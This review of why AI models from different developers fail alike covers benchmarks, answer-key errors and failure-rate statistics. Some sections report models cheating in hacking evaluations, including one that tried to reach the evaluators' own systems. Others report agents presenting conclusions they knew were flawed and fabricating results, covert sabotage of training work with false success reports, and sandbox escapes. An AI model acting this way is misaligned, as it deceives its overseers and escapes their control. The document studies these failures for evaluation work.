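Researchers usually propose four reasons why models from different developers fail alike. The models may have learned from the same data, gone through similar training, copied one another's outputs, or used the same architecture (the network's basic design).

The case that shared training data makes models fail in the same places is strongest in theory. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a small group of people who may be missing from a dataset that several developers use. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the sample misses the group, every model trained on it may fail for everyone in the group.

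Cohen and colleagues contrast this with failures that come from random choices during training, which another run on the same data may avoid. A developer could test which kind a failure is by training the model several times on the same data, changing only the random choices. A failure that appears in every run probably comes from the data or the method, and one that appears in only some runs depends at least partly on those choices. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, and training a large one repeatedly would be very expensive.

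Begin and colleagues directly tested the effect of preference training, in which a model learns to favor the answers that people or other models preferred. They compared versions of the same model from before and after this training. In one family of models, r rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is good evidence that preference training raises correlation, but only between runs of a single model. The training may just make a model more consistent with itself. They got a similar rise, from 0.54 to 0.85, by turning down the randomness with which a model picks its words. To show that preference training makes rival companies' models converge, researchers would need to compare different models before and after it.

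The evidence on copying is mostly suggestive. Tieman and Markou mention distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, as a possible reason why models are so alike, but they did not test it. In one unusual case, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Question difficulty can't easily explain agreement that close, but the result doesn't show how the models are connected or whether either company copied the other.

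The effect of architecture is hard to separate from the effects of data and training. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture agreed more, but many open models with the same architecture are modified versions of one original model, so they also share its data and training. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, since models with different architectures also agreed more than chance predicts.

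Ghanem points out that even after switching vendors, much of the public training data stays the same. To check for this overlap, Ghanem proposes that researchers plant harmless marked examples in public sources and see which models later reproduce them. If two models reproduced the same examples, that would show directly that they had learned from the same material, but not that the material caused a particular failure.

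Tieman and Markou propose a way to choose less similar models without knowing the cause. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers that follow similar patterns compress better as a pair. After adjusting for length, character frequencies, meaning and ability, they found that pairs with less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The effect was small, with an average correlation of −0.22. It was about half that size when they used better software to compare meaning. Still, groups of five models chosen this way gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

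### Faulty answer keys and other doubts

Some of the agreement on "wrong" answers may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will appear to make the same error. This affects accurate models most, because these false errors make up a larger share of their total.

Faulty answer keys could produce the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, in which better models agree more on their errors. Suppose that 3% of the answers in a four-option test's key are wrong and that the models' real mistakes are independent. Two models that are truly right 60% of the time would have an error agreement of about 36%, close to chance, while two that are truly right 95% of the time would have an error agreement of about 89%. Faulty keys can't easily explain the high agreement among weaker models, or the large differences between pairs of similar accuracy.

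Forecasting avoids the problem because the answers come from real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it stayed about the same when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. This correlation is weaker evidence of shared failures than it looks, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Any two forecasters' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, and will be correlated even if both forecasters guess at random around 50%. Stronger evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

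Reference programs serve as answer keys for code, too. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a specification that was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and the agents' interpretation was arguably as good as the reference program's. But the researchers read the code and confirmed that the mistake about circles was a plain error.

Results from multiple-choice tests may not apply to agents. An agent can go wrong in far more ways than a four-option question allows, and an early difference between two runs may send them in different directions. But an agent's outputs become its later inputs, so Tieman and Markou suggest that biases shared by several models could build up over a long task. They left this for future work. The closest test so far is the experiment by Ron and colleagues, which involved a single short program with an unusually precise specification.

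In both N-version experiments, a tester who looked only for shared failures would have missed most of the worst program's failures. That program caused more than half of all the failures in each experiment. At least 87% of its failures in the students' experiment, and 96% in the agents', occurred on tests that every other program passed.

### When every system fails the same person

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same or very similar algorithms. The main worry is systemic exclusion, in which one person gets a bad result from every provider and has no alternative.

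The audit by Toups and colleagues shows that having a choice of providers can give little protection. It covered nine commercial systems and eleven datasets, and in every dataset all the systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of photographs, the three systems misread the facial expression in 28.3%, 34.3% and 38.8% of cases. With independent errors, all three would have been wrong on 3.8% of the photographs, but they were all wrong on 15.2%. When the most accurate system misread a face, the other two also misread it 54% of the time.

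Kim and colleagues simulated the same problem in hiring. They had 20 language models rate 60 real resumes against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every exclusion was necessarily a mistake.

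The results of a second simulation were more favorable to monoculture. Each of 30 firms had one job to fill, and a firm whose first choice went elsewhere made an offer to someone else, so the firms hired the same number of people however they chose. When all the firms used one model, the people who got jobs had employers they liked better, because the same few applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Applicants also gained less from applying to more firms. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

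The firms did worst with a single shared model because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. They did best when they used the latest models from several developers. Those models' errors were more correlated than the errors of randomly selected models, but the models were accurate enough to make up for it.

The benefit to applicants depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so that one person's rejection becomes another's offer. Medical diagnosis and speech recognition have no fixed number of correct results, so when every model misses one patient's cancer, no other patient becomes more likely to get a correct diagnosis.

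## Benchmarks built to compare failures across systems

Most benchmark results give one score per model, which is little help to a hospital that wants to know whether every diagnostic model on the market misses the same cancers. Scores are enough to rank models, and ranking takes few tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks for AI agents and found that three representative tasks from a benchmark usually ranked the systems almost as the whole benchmark did, with an average correlation of 0.92. But three tasks would reveal very little about which failures the systems share.

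### What the design needs

A benchmark for shared failures should start by defining a failure mode precisely enough that two people reading the same output would agree on whether it occurred. For example, "reports a scan as clear when it shows a tumor" is specific enough, but "gives bad medical advice" is too broad.

The tester also has to decide which models to include, and the right choice depends on the purpose. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses 114 models, chosen so that no two have very similar records of right and wrong answers. This keeps near-copies of one model from counting as separate evidence. A regulator who wants to know how many people a failure affects should include the near-copies, since each has its own users.

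Every system should be tested under the same conditions. For agents, these include the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. On 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 19.5% in Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line. Terminus-2 has no built-in tools for images or the web, so if every model fails an image task in it, the cause may be the harness rather than the models. Running each model in two harnesses helps to distinguish these causes but is expensive. Shi and colleagues did this for eight models in their main evaluation, which took about 300,000 runs and more than $300,000 of computing.

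The tester must keep each system's answer to each task, because nobody can rebuild a failure matrix from averages. For example, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, describe two models whose totals differed by seven answers out of 5,761. One was better at putting adjectives in order, and the other at a type of logic puzzle.

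Stored answers also help expose faults in the test. In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) introduced a leaderboard that publishes every request and response. In June 2026 they corrected a bug that had left out the background text for some questions in two of the leaderboard's seven tests. The scores changed only slightly, but a bug like this can affect every model at once and look like a shared weakness in reading Arabic.

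The tasks should be a sample of the situations the tester cares about. If a hospital's benchmark consists of clear textbook scans, the models may share few failures on it but many on the blurred scans that doctors find hard.

### Tasks that everyone passes or fails

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Land and Bikel give a common version, the two-parameter logistic model:

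P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

The formula also gives the information in one answer, a²P(1 − P), which measures how much the answer helps the tester estimate the model's ability. The table shows this amount for a model with an ability of 1 and three tasks, each with a discrimination of 1.

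| Task difficulty | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98% | 0.018 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.018 |

The middle task is about 14 times as informative as the others. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found the same pattern in real benchmark questions, which were most informative when their difficulty was close to the model's ability.

A task that every model passes therefore gives little information about how the models differ. It also doesn't show how close they came to failing, and they might all fail a slightly harder version. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their 20,986 questions before fitting their model because every generative model had given the same answer to each. Most of these were questions that all the models got right, and many concerned safety.

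The same filter also removed the questions that every model got wrong, which Land and Bikel examined separately. These questions are the systemic failures, so filtering designed to help measure ability can remove the most important columns of the failure matrix.

Many tasks that look impossible are broken. Shi and colleagues took the 1,311 tasks that three leading models had solved in at most a third of their attempts, and put them through a series of checks by a language model and 14 human reviewers. About a third of the hardest candidates were broken. Some had hidden requirements, like the coding tasks that Jiang and colleagues examined. Four others depended on simulated events that the testing software never triggered, so every agent ran out of time.

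When at least some models pass, the pattern of results offers a clue. On a hard question with a correct answer key, stronger models do better. If the key is wrong, stronger models often do worse, because they are more likely to choose the answer that is really right. Land and Bikel tested which pattern fitted each question with a longer formula:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor, c, allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely able model will match the answer key. The method fits each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flags the question if d = 0 fits better. For one flagged question, the reply marked as better in the answer key claimed that Japanese businesswomen are expected to take the lead in meetings.

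Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding ambiguous ones, 95% had wrong answer keys. That figure relies on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. A false belief shared by strong models would produce the same pattern as a wrong key, and GPT-5.4 might share that belief too, so a person still has to check the questions that matter most.

Item response theory can also give a better baseline for joint failures than the models' average error rates, because it accounts for how hard each task is. Suppose the formula predicts that three models will fail a particular task with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%. If only ability and difficulty connect their failures, all three will fail 21% of the time.

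The weakness of this baseline is that its difficulty estimates come from the models themselves. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such estimates describe the tasks relative to the models analyzed. If every model shares a blind spot, the formula will simply rate the affected tasks as difficult. Results from people on the same tasks can help, as the dermatologists' did in the study of skin photographs. Estimates also may not carry over to other versions of a test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that a question's discrimination in one language was a poor guide to that in another.

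### Five models that cheated

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) examined one failure mode in five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to hack into a simulated computer system, within set rules, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI defined cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition does not consider intent, so an honest misunderstanding can count as cheating. AISI did not prompt any models to cheat.

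All five frontier AI models tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
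| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate represents 67 of 475 runs, and the other four rates are consistent with the same total. At that sample size, the small gaps between the OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

AISI used a language model to monitor runs for cheating. The model read each run's actions and any available reasoning, then labeled the whole run and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand.

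Because the monitor may miss some cheating, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. If the monitor caught 80% of the cheating runs and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 17.6%. The monitor may miss a larger share than AISI estimates, because the examples people find by hand may be the more obvious ones.

Comparing the models also requires assuming that the monitor misses about the same share of each model's cheating. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. Anthropic's monitor performed very unevenly on two of Anthropic's own models, which is a reason to give the ranking little weight.

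The finding that all five models cheat is better supported, but the rates don't show whether the models cheated on the same tasks. If all five cheated on one task, its rules might be unclear, whereas cheating on different tasks would suggest a more general tendency. The OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet for solutions, while the Claude models more often got around the restrictions of the test environment. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability and suspects that training methods matter more, though five models from two companies provide little evidence.

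AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model kept trying to cheat until it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The task was useless as a test of hacking ability, but it showed how far a model might go when it had no legitimate way to succeed, so testers who delete every broken task may lose such evidence.

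### HELM and AILuminate

AISI designed its study around one behavior, but shared test suites cover many. HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, runs many models on established datasets through one interface. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether chat systems give harmful replies.

| | HELM | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Mainly ability, with some tests of bias and toxicity | Safety in 12 hazard categories |
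| Tasks | Established datasets | 12,000 public and 12,000 private prompts per language |
| Results | Scores, with individual prompts and responses | Overall and hazard grades |
| Current state | Maintenance only | Safety v1.0 and a draft jailbreak test, v0.5 |

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* is the better source for a failure matrix because it lets users inspect individual prompts and responses. Kim and colleagues used it for part of their study of shared errors. But HELM's leaderboards have accepted no new evaluations since June 1, 2026, under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Its records will become less representative of the systems people use, and some tests may stop working as companies change or withdraw their models.

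MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models tested across AILuminate's safety and jailbreak benchmarks. AILuminate's grades are less suited to finding shared failures, because most of them depend on a reference system. A system is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as the reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If the reference system and every tested system gave dangerous answers to the same 2% of prompts, all of them would be graded "Good" despite sharing a failure. Only the top grade, "Excellent", uses a fixed standard of fewer than 0.1% violating replies. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system achieved it.

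MLCommons tested 39 models with jailbreaks for its AILuminate benchmark, and all of them did worse than they had on ordinary prompts. Passing an easy test can therefore be weak evidence of how a model will do under attack. The result doesn't show whether the same attacks worked on all 39 models, and the v0.5 results don't name the systems, so buyers can't use them to choose between products.

Each test in the safety benchmark also covers only a single prompt and reply, so the benchmark cannot detect failures that develop over a long conversation. MLCommons (2026) has released a first draft of principles for testing the reliability of agents, mainly to collect comments.

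### The same failures in every agent

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built an agent benchmark around failure patterns. They ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks based on published work, and kept the code, data, logs and reports from all 800 runs. Experts read some of the runs and developed a list of 45 patterns. An AI agent then searched every run for these patterns.

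This judge could open files and run code, which it needed because many failures appear only when someone compares a report with the work behind it. On 50 runs that experts had also labeled, it agreed with them at a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a judge model that read only the transcript.

The most common pattern, in 82.5% of runs, was an agent finding a serious flaw in its own work and reporting the conclusion anyway. In one run, the agent claimed that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and the result "uninterpretable", but it left the claim in the abstract.

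Four other patterns were among the ten most common in every combination, including exaggerating results while hiding negative ones. Fabrication varied much more. Claude Opus 4.8 invented results in 3 of its 100 runs and Qwen3.7 Max in 36 of its 100, so some developers have far more fabrication to fix than others.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the same patterns recur in all eight combinations and that the underlying fault therefore lies in the models. The common patterns clearly recur, but not all 45 can appear in every combination, because one appeared only once and another only three times. The average run also contained about 16 of the 45 patterns, so many would appear in every combination even if the systems had little in common.

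Attributing the failures to the models is harder to justify, because each model ran in only one harness. Six used Claude Code, while GPT-5 mini used Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash used Gemini CLI. The setup did not force agents to correct flaws they had found. Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could reject a report until the agent fixed the problem or changed the claim, but they did not test this. If it worked, developers could reduce the most common failure without retraining the models.

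Shi and colleagues' design separates models from harnesses better. They examined 6,028 failed runs from three leading models, each in two harnesses. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code changes that broke hidden tests were the main failures throughout. Their judge was less reliable, however, with a kappa of 0.51 against human labels. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found five of six broad failure mechanisms in all ten models and all seven harnesses it tested on general tasks. It selected runs partly by score, so its counts don't show how common each mechanism is.

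### Leaks, saturation and mismatched tasks

Test data has leaked if a model saw the answers before the test or found them during it. A leak can hide a shared failure, because several models trained on the same leaked answers may all pass a task they could not otherwise do. Wrong answer keys can help reveal leaks. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys they had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its developer may have accidentally trained it on the test questions, or tuned it too closely to that kind of benchmark.

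Keeping the tasks private, as MLCommons does with half its prompts, makes this kind of leak less likely, but outsiders then can't check those tasks for mistakes. For *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, Stanford's AIMS laboratory instead kept a set of AI systems' recorded answers secret. Entrants wrote programs to predict which questions a system would get right, and the organizers scored the programs on those unreleased answers.

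Keeping tasks private doesn't stop an agent from finding a solution during a test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search its old transcripts and found that agents had cheated successfully on coding and hacking benchmarks, some by obtaining solutions and others by exploiting the scoring. A tester can cut off the internet, but then the test no longer resembles jobs where agents use the internet. Reading the transcripts avoids that problem but takes time, and AISI says that checking for cheating delays its results.

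Saturation occurs when the best models do so well on a benchmark that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) is a systematic study of this problem. Leading models scored above 90% on 13 of Shi and colleagues' 54 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists several well-known tests as "legacy", including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam.

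A saturated benchmark may still help find shared failures. If ten models each score 95% and all miss the same 5% of tasks, those tasks deserve attention once someone has checked that they aren't broken.

The usual remedy for saturation is a harder benchmark, such as Harbor-Index, a set of 82 tasks selected by Shi and colleagues. No system has passed more than 30% of them. Building Harbor-Index took months of accumulated testing and several rounds of human review, and results on a new benchmark can't be compared with older ones. To make the benchmark difficult, Shi and colleagues picked tasks that three particular models mostly failed, so those models are bound to fail together on it more often than they would on ordinary work.

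A task can also measure something other than the trait it is meant to measure. Luo and colleagues analyzed 1,348 models on a benchmark that includes 250 yes-or-no questions about following directions. Some models did relatively better when the correct answer was "Yes" and others when it was "No", so the questions fell into two groups by correct answer. If ten models leaned toward "No", they would tend to fail the same "Yes" questions, and a tester might mistake this for a shared weakness in following directions.

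Luo and colleagues estimated how much these tendencies contributed to each model's score and removed that contribution. Two models whose totals differed by 14 answers out of 5,761 moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. They also found that the grouping by correct answer was stronger when the evaluation scored option letters such as A and B than when it scored the text of the options.

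A tester could therefore run each question in several formats and look for failures that persist, which requires running the benchmark several times. Adjusting the scores afterwards takes less computation but is riskier, because questions whose answer is "Yes" may differ in content from those whose answer is "No". The adjustment could then also remove real differences in skill.

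## Estimating how often a failure occurs

In AISI's study of cheating, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. Another 475 runs on the same tasks would probably have given a slightly different figure, because a model doesn't behave identically every time. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, runs from 11.3% to 17.5%. If testers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

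### A range for the rate

The Wilson interval suits failure counts because it still works when the counts are small. If p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends of the range are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work when a tester sees no failures. It gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the failure is impossible, even after only 20 runs. With no failures, Wilson's upper limit is z²/(n + z²). That is 3.84/23.84, or about 16%, for 20 runs, and 3.84/203.84, or about 1.9%, for 200 runs. The 16% limit is reasonable because a model that fails 16% of the time still has about a 3% chance of completing 20 runs without failing.

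Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Wilson intervals in simulations with 20 runs per model. In one scenario, an AI agent at an AI company worked on a fictional training experiment to which it had earlier objected. A judge model looked for covert sabotage, in which the agent secretly changed the work and presented it as legitimate. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced essential data with zeros and then reported that the training had completed successfully. The counts for the 12 models give these intervals:

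| Model | Runs with covert sabotage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 34% to 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |
| Each of the ten others | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |

Gemini clearly had a higher rate than Kimi in this scenario, but Kimi may be no worse than the ten models that showed no covert sabotage. Lynch and colleagues say 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs in a model but are too few to rank models.

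These intervals account only for chance variation between runs, not for any sabotage the judge missed. The researchers developed the scenario by testing versions of it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might have done worse in a scenario developed around them.

### Combining results from several models

Pooling the 200 clean runs from the ten models with no covert sabotage gives an upper limit of 1.9%. If the runs are independent, that is a fair limit on the ten models' average rate in this scenario, but not on each model's rate. One model could sabotage the work 16% of the time and the other nine never, and the average would be only 1.6%. To apply the 1.9% limit to every model, a tester must either assume that all ten have the same rate or do 200 runs on each.

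Choosing those ten after seeing the results also leaves out the two models that failed. Across all 12 models, the failure rate was 12 in 240, or 5%, and 11 of the 12 failures came from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A multilevel statistical model assumes that each AI system has its own failure rate and that these rates vary around a population average. This avoids treating the systems as identical or as unrelated. The model estimates the average, the spread and the individual rates together.

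Lynch and colleagues' broader count of unauthorized interventions includes cases where the agent changed or blocked the work but told the team. By this count, the 12 models intervened in 100 of 240 runs, ranging from 2 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 19 of 20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' observed rates had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with the roughly 11 expected if they all had the same true rate.

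| Method | Average rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 240 runs | 42% | 36% to 48% |
| Let the models' rates differ | 42% | 27% to 57% |

The second interval is wider because it treats the 12 models as a sample from a larger population. Testing more models would narrow it far more than thousands of extra runs on the same 12, which would only reduce it from about 15 points either side of the average to about 14.

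A multilevel model also moves extreme rates toward the average, since they are probably due partly to luck. A simple version moves Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 95% to about 85% and Opus 4.7's from 10% to about 16%. This usually improves the estimates when each AI system has few runs, but it can make a real outlier look less extreme than it is. For example, covert sabotage was concentrated in one system, so moving that system's rate toward the average would be misleading.

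The 12 models are also less varied than 12 unrelated models would be, because five are Claude models, two are GPT models and two are Gemini models. If two models are nearly identical, running each 20 times is more like running one model 40 times than testing two different models. By the formula for the effective number of independent models, five models with an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models.

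A tester can allow for this by adding a level for the developer, which accounts for how much models from the same developer resemble each other. The resemblance was weak in this scenario, as the five Claude models intervened in from 2 to 13 of their 20 runs. But with only one or two models from most developers, a tester can't estimate the resemblance reliably.

### The problem of many comparisons

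Suppose a tester checks 14 models for 17 behaviors. For each combination, the tester asks whether the judge flags the model more often than it flags harmless runs by mistake. That makes 238 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find. If none of the models had any of the behaviors, about 12 of the 238 tests would still look significant. (With only 20 runs per test the number would be lower, because small counts rarely match the 5% level exactly.)

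The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, here to about 0.02%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also misses more real failures. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, a model needs 4 flagged runs out of 20 to look significant without the correction and 7 with it. A model with a true flag rate of 20% has a 59% chance of reaching 4 but only a 9% chance of reaching 7.

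The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, so a few may be wrong. The tester ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect. The tester can report the top 30 of 238 results, with an expected false share of at most 5%, if the 30th p-value is no higher than 30 × 0.05/238, or about 0.6%.

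Recurrence across models is also evidence that a failure is real. If false alarms are independent and each test has a 5% chance of one, the chance that four or more of the 14 models trigger one for the same behavior is only about 0.4%. But false alarms may well not be independent. If the judge wrongly labels a harmless phrase as deception, it will do so for every model that uses the phrase, and these false alarms will look like a recurring failure.

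A sensible next step is to repeat the promising tests with new runs. Of 12 false alarms caused by chance, fewer than one on average would appear again in a second test at the 5% level. The judge would repeat any systematic mistake, so someone also needs to read a sample of the transcripts.

### Asking the same question many times

Safety benchmarks often give a model each prompt only once, so they are poor at finding occasional failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave about 225 prompts to GPT-4o and three smaller open models. The models answered each prompt three times in the first round and 20 to 100 times in the second, depending on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

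In the first round, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures in three samples. This is weak evidence of safety, because the Wilson interval for the failure rate still goes up to 56%. A prompt that causes a failure 5% of the time will produce no failures in three samples 86% of the time, but in 50 samples only 8%.

For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 samples. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Some models alternated between refusing and obeying the same harmful request. The models are old, so the method matters more now than the particular rates.

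Taking more samples raises the chance of seeing at least one failure, but the expected proportion of failures is the same in three samples as in 100. Broadwater's description of failure rates as rising with the number of samples is therefore misleading. If the proportion itself consistently rises, the tester should check whether the settings or the scoring changed.

Sampling each prompt many times means testing fewer prompts. With 3,000 runs, a tester could use 1,000 prompts three times each or 60 prompts 50 times each. The first plan gives a better estimate of the average failure rate, for the same reason that we learn more about a population by testing more models than by repeating runs on a few. The second plan is better for checking whether a particular prompt is reliably safe.

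### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even 100 samples per prompt will rarely reveal a failure that happens once in a million uses. Jones and colleagues forecast such failures from prompts on which the model came relatively close to failing. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response will show the unwanted behavior. When the behavior is a specific output, a tester can calculate this chance from the probability the model assigns to each word, even if the output never appears in a sample.

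Next, the researchers look at the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict rare floods, describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets larger. In their method, if p is the highest elicitation probability, −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose −ln p is 12 for the worst of 100 prompts and 9 for the worst of 1,000. The factor is 0.75, and a tester can continue the pattern:

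| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that the worst prompt causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12.0 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.0 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.8 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 3.8 | 2.2% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no failures here, but the forecast is that a million users' prompts will include one with about a 1 in 45 chance of causing a failure each time it is tried.

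Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast the appearance of unwanted behaviors, including help with dangerous chemistry, when query volume increased by up to a thousandfold. A developer who tests thousands of prompts and expects billions would have to extrapolate much further.

The forecasts also lacked uncertainty estimates, which Jones and colleagues list as a possible improvement. A small error can change a forecast substantially. If the factor in the example were 0.80 instead of 0.75, the forecast for a million prompts would be 1.0% instead of 2.2%. Jones and colleagues also suggest checking whether the extreme-value distribution fits each case and whether the test prompts represent the most dangerous prompts users will send. A developer could catch a forecast that is going wrong by continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release and updating the forecast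 as real prompts arrive.

### Out of how many?

The denominator, the number of uses or runs out of which a tester counts failures, can change a rate more than any of these corrections. For example, an agent might try to escape from its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. Suppose it tries in 1.5% of the tasks it cannot solve any other way, and never in other tasks. If one task in 1,000 is of that kind, its rate across all tasks is 0.0015%, or 15 attempts per million. The 1.5% rate is more useful for judging how the agent behaves when it is stuck, while the 0.0015% rate is more useful for predicting how many attempts a company will see, but only if the company's agents meet such tasks equally often.

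Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 show how much the choice matters. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something helpful just outside. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, and a separate escape test has more than 1,800, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*. Anthropic's search of its past evaluations is at the other extreme. It covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved the attacks on real targets, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026).

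| Event counted | Models | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside the sandbox | Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | Siren scenarios | 21% to 32% |
| Using what was outside in a way the task clearly did not allow | Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | Siren scenarios | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Using outside material | Opus 5.5 | Scenarios in the separate escape test | 3.3% |
| Attacking a real target | Various Claude models | Past evaluation runs | 0.004% |

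The reported failure rate therefore depends on which behavior is counted. New Claude models leave their sandboxes in up to a third of cases but misuse what they find in under 2%. Because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary use.

The last rate is low partly because few of the 141,006 runs put a real target within the model's reach. Dividing by only those runs would better measure the models' behavior. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs would halve the rate. This may be reasonable, since four of the runs affected the same organization and may not be independent.

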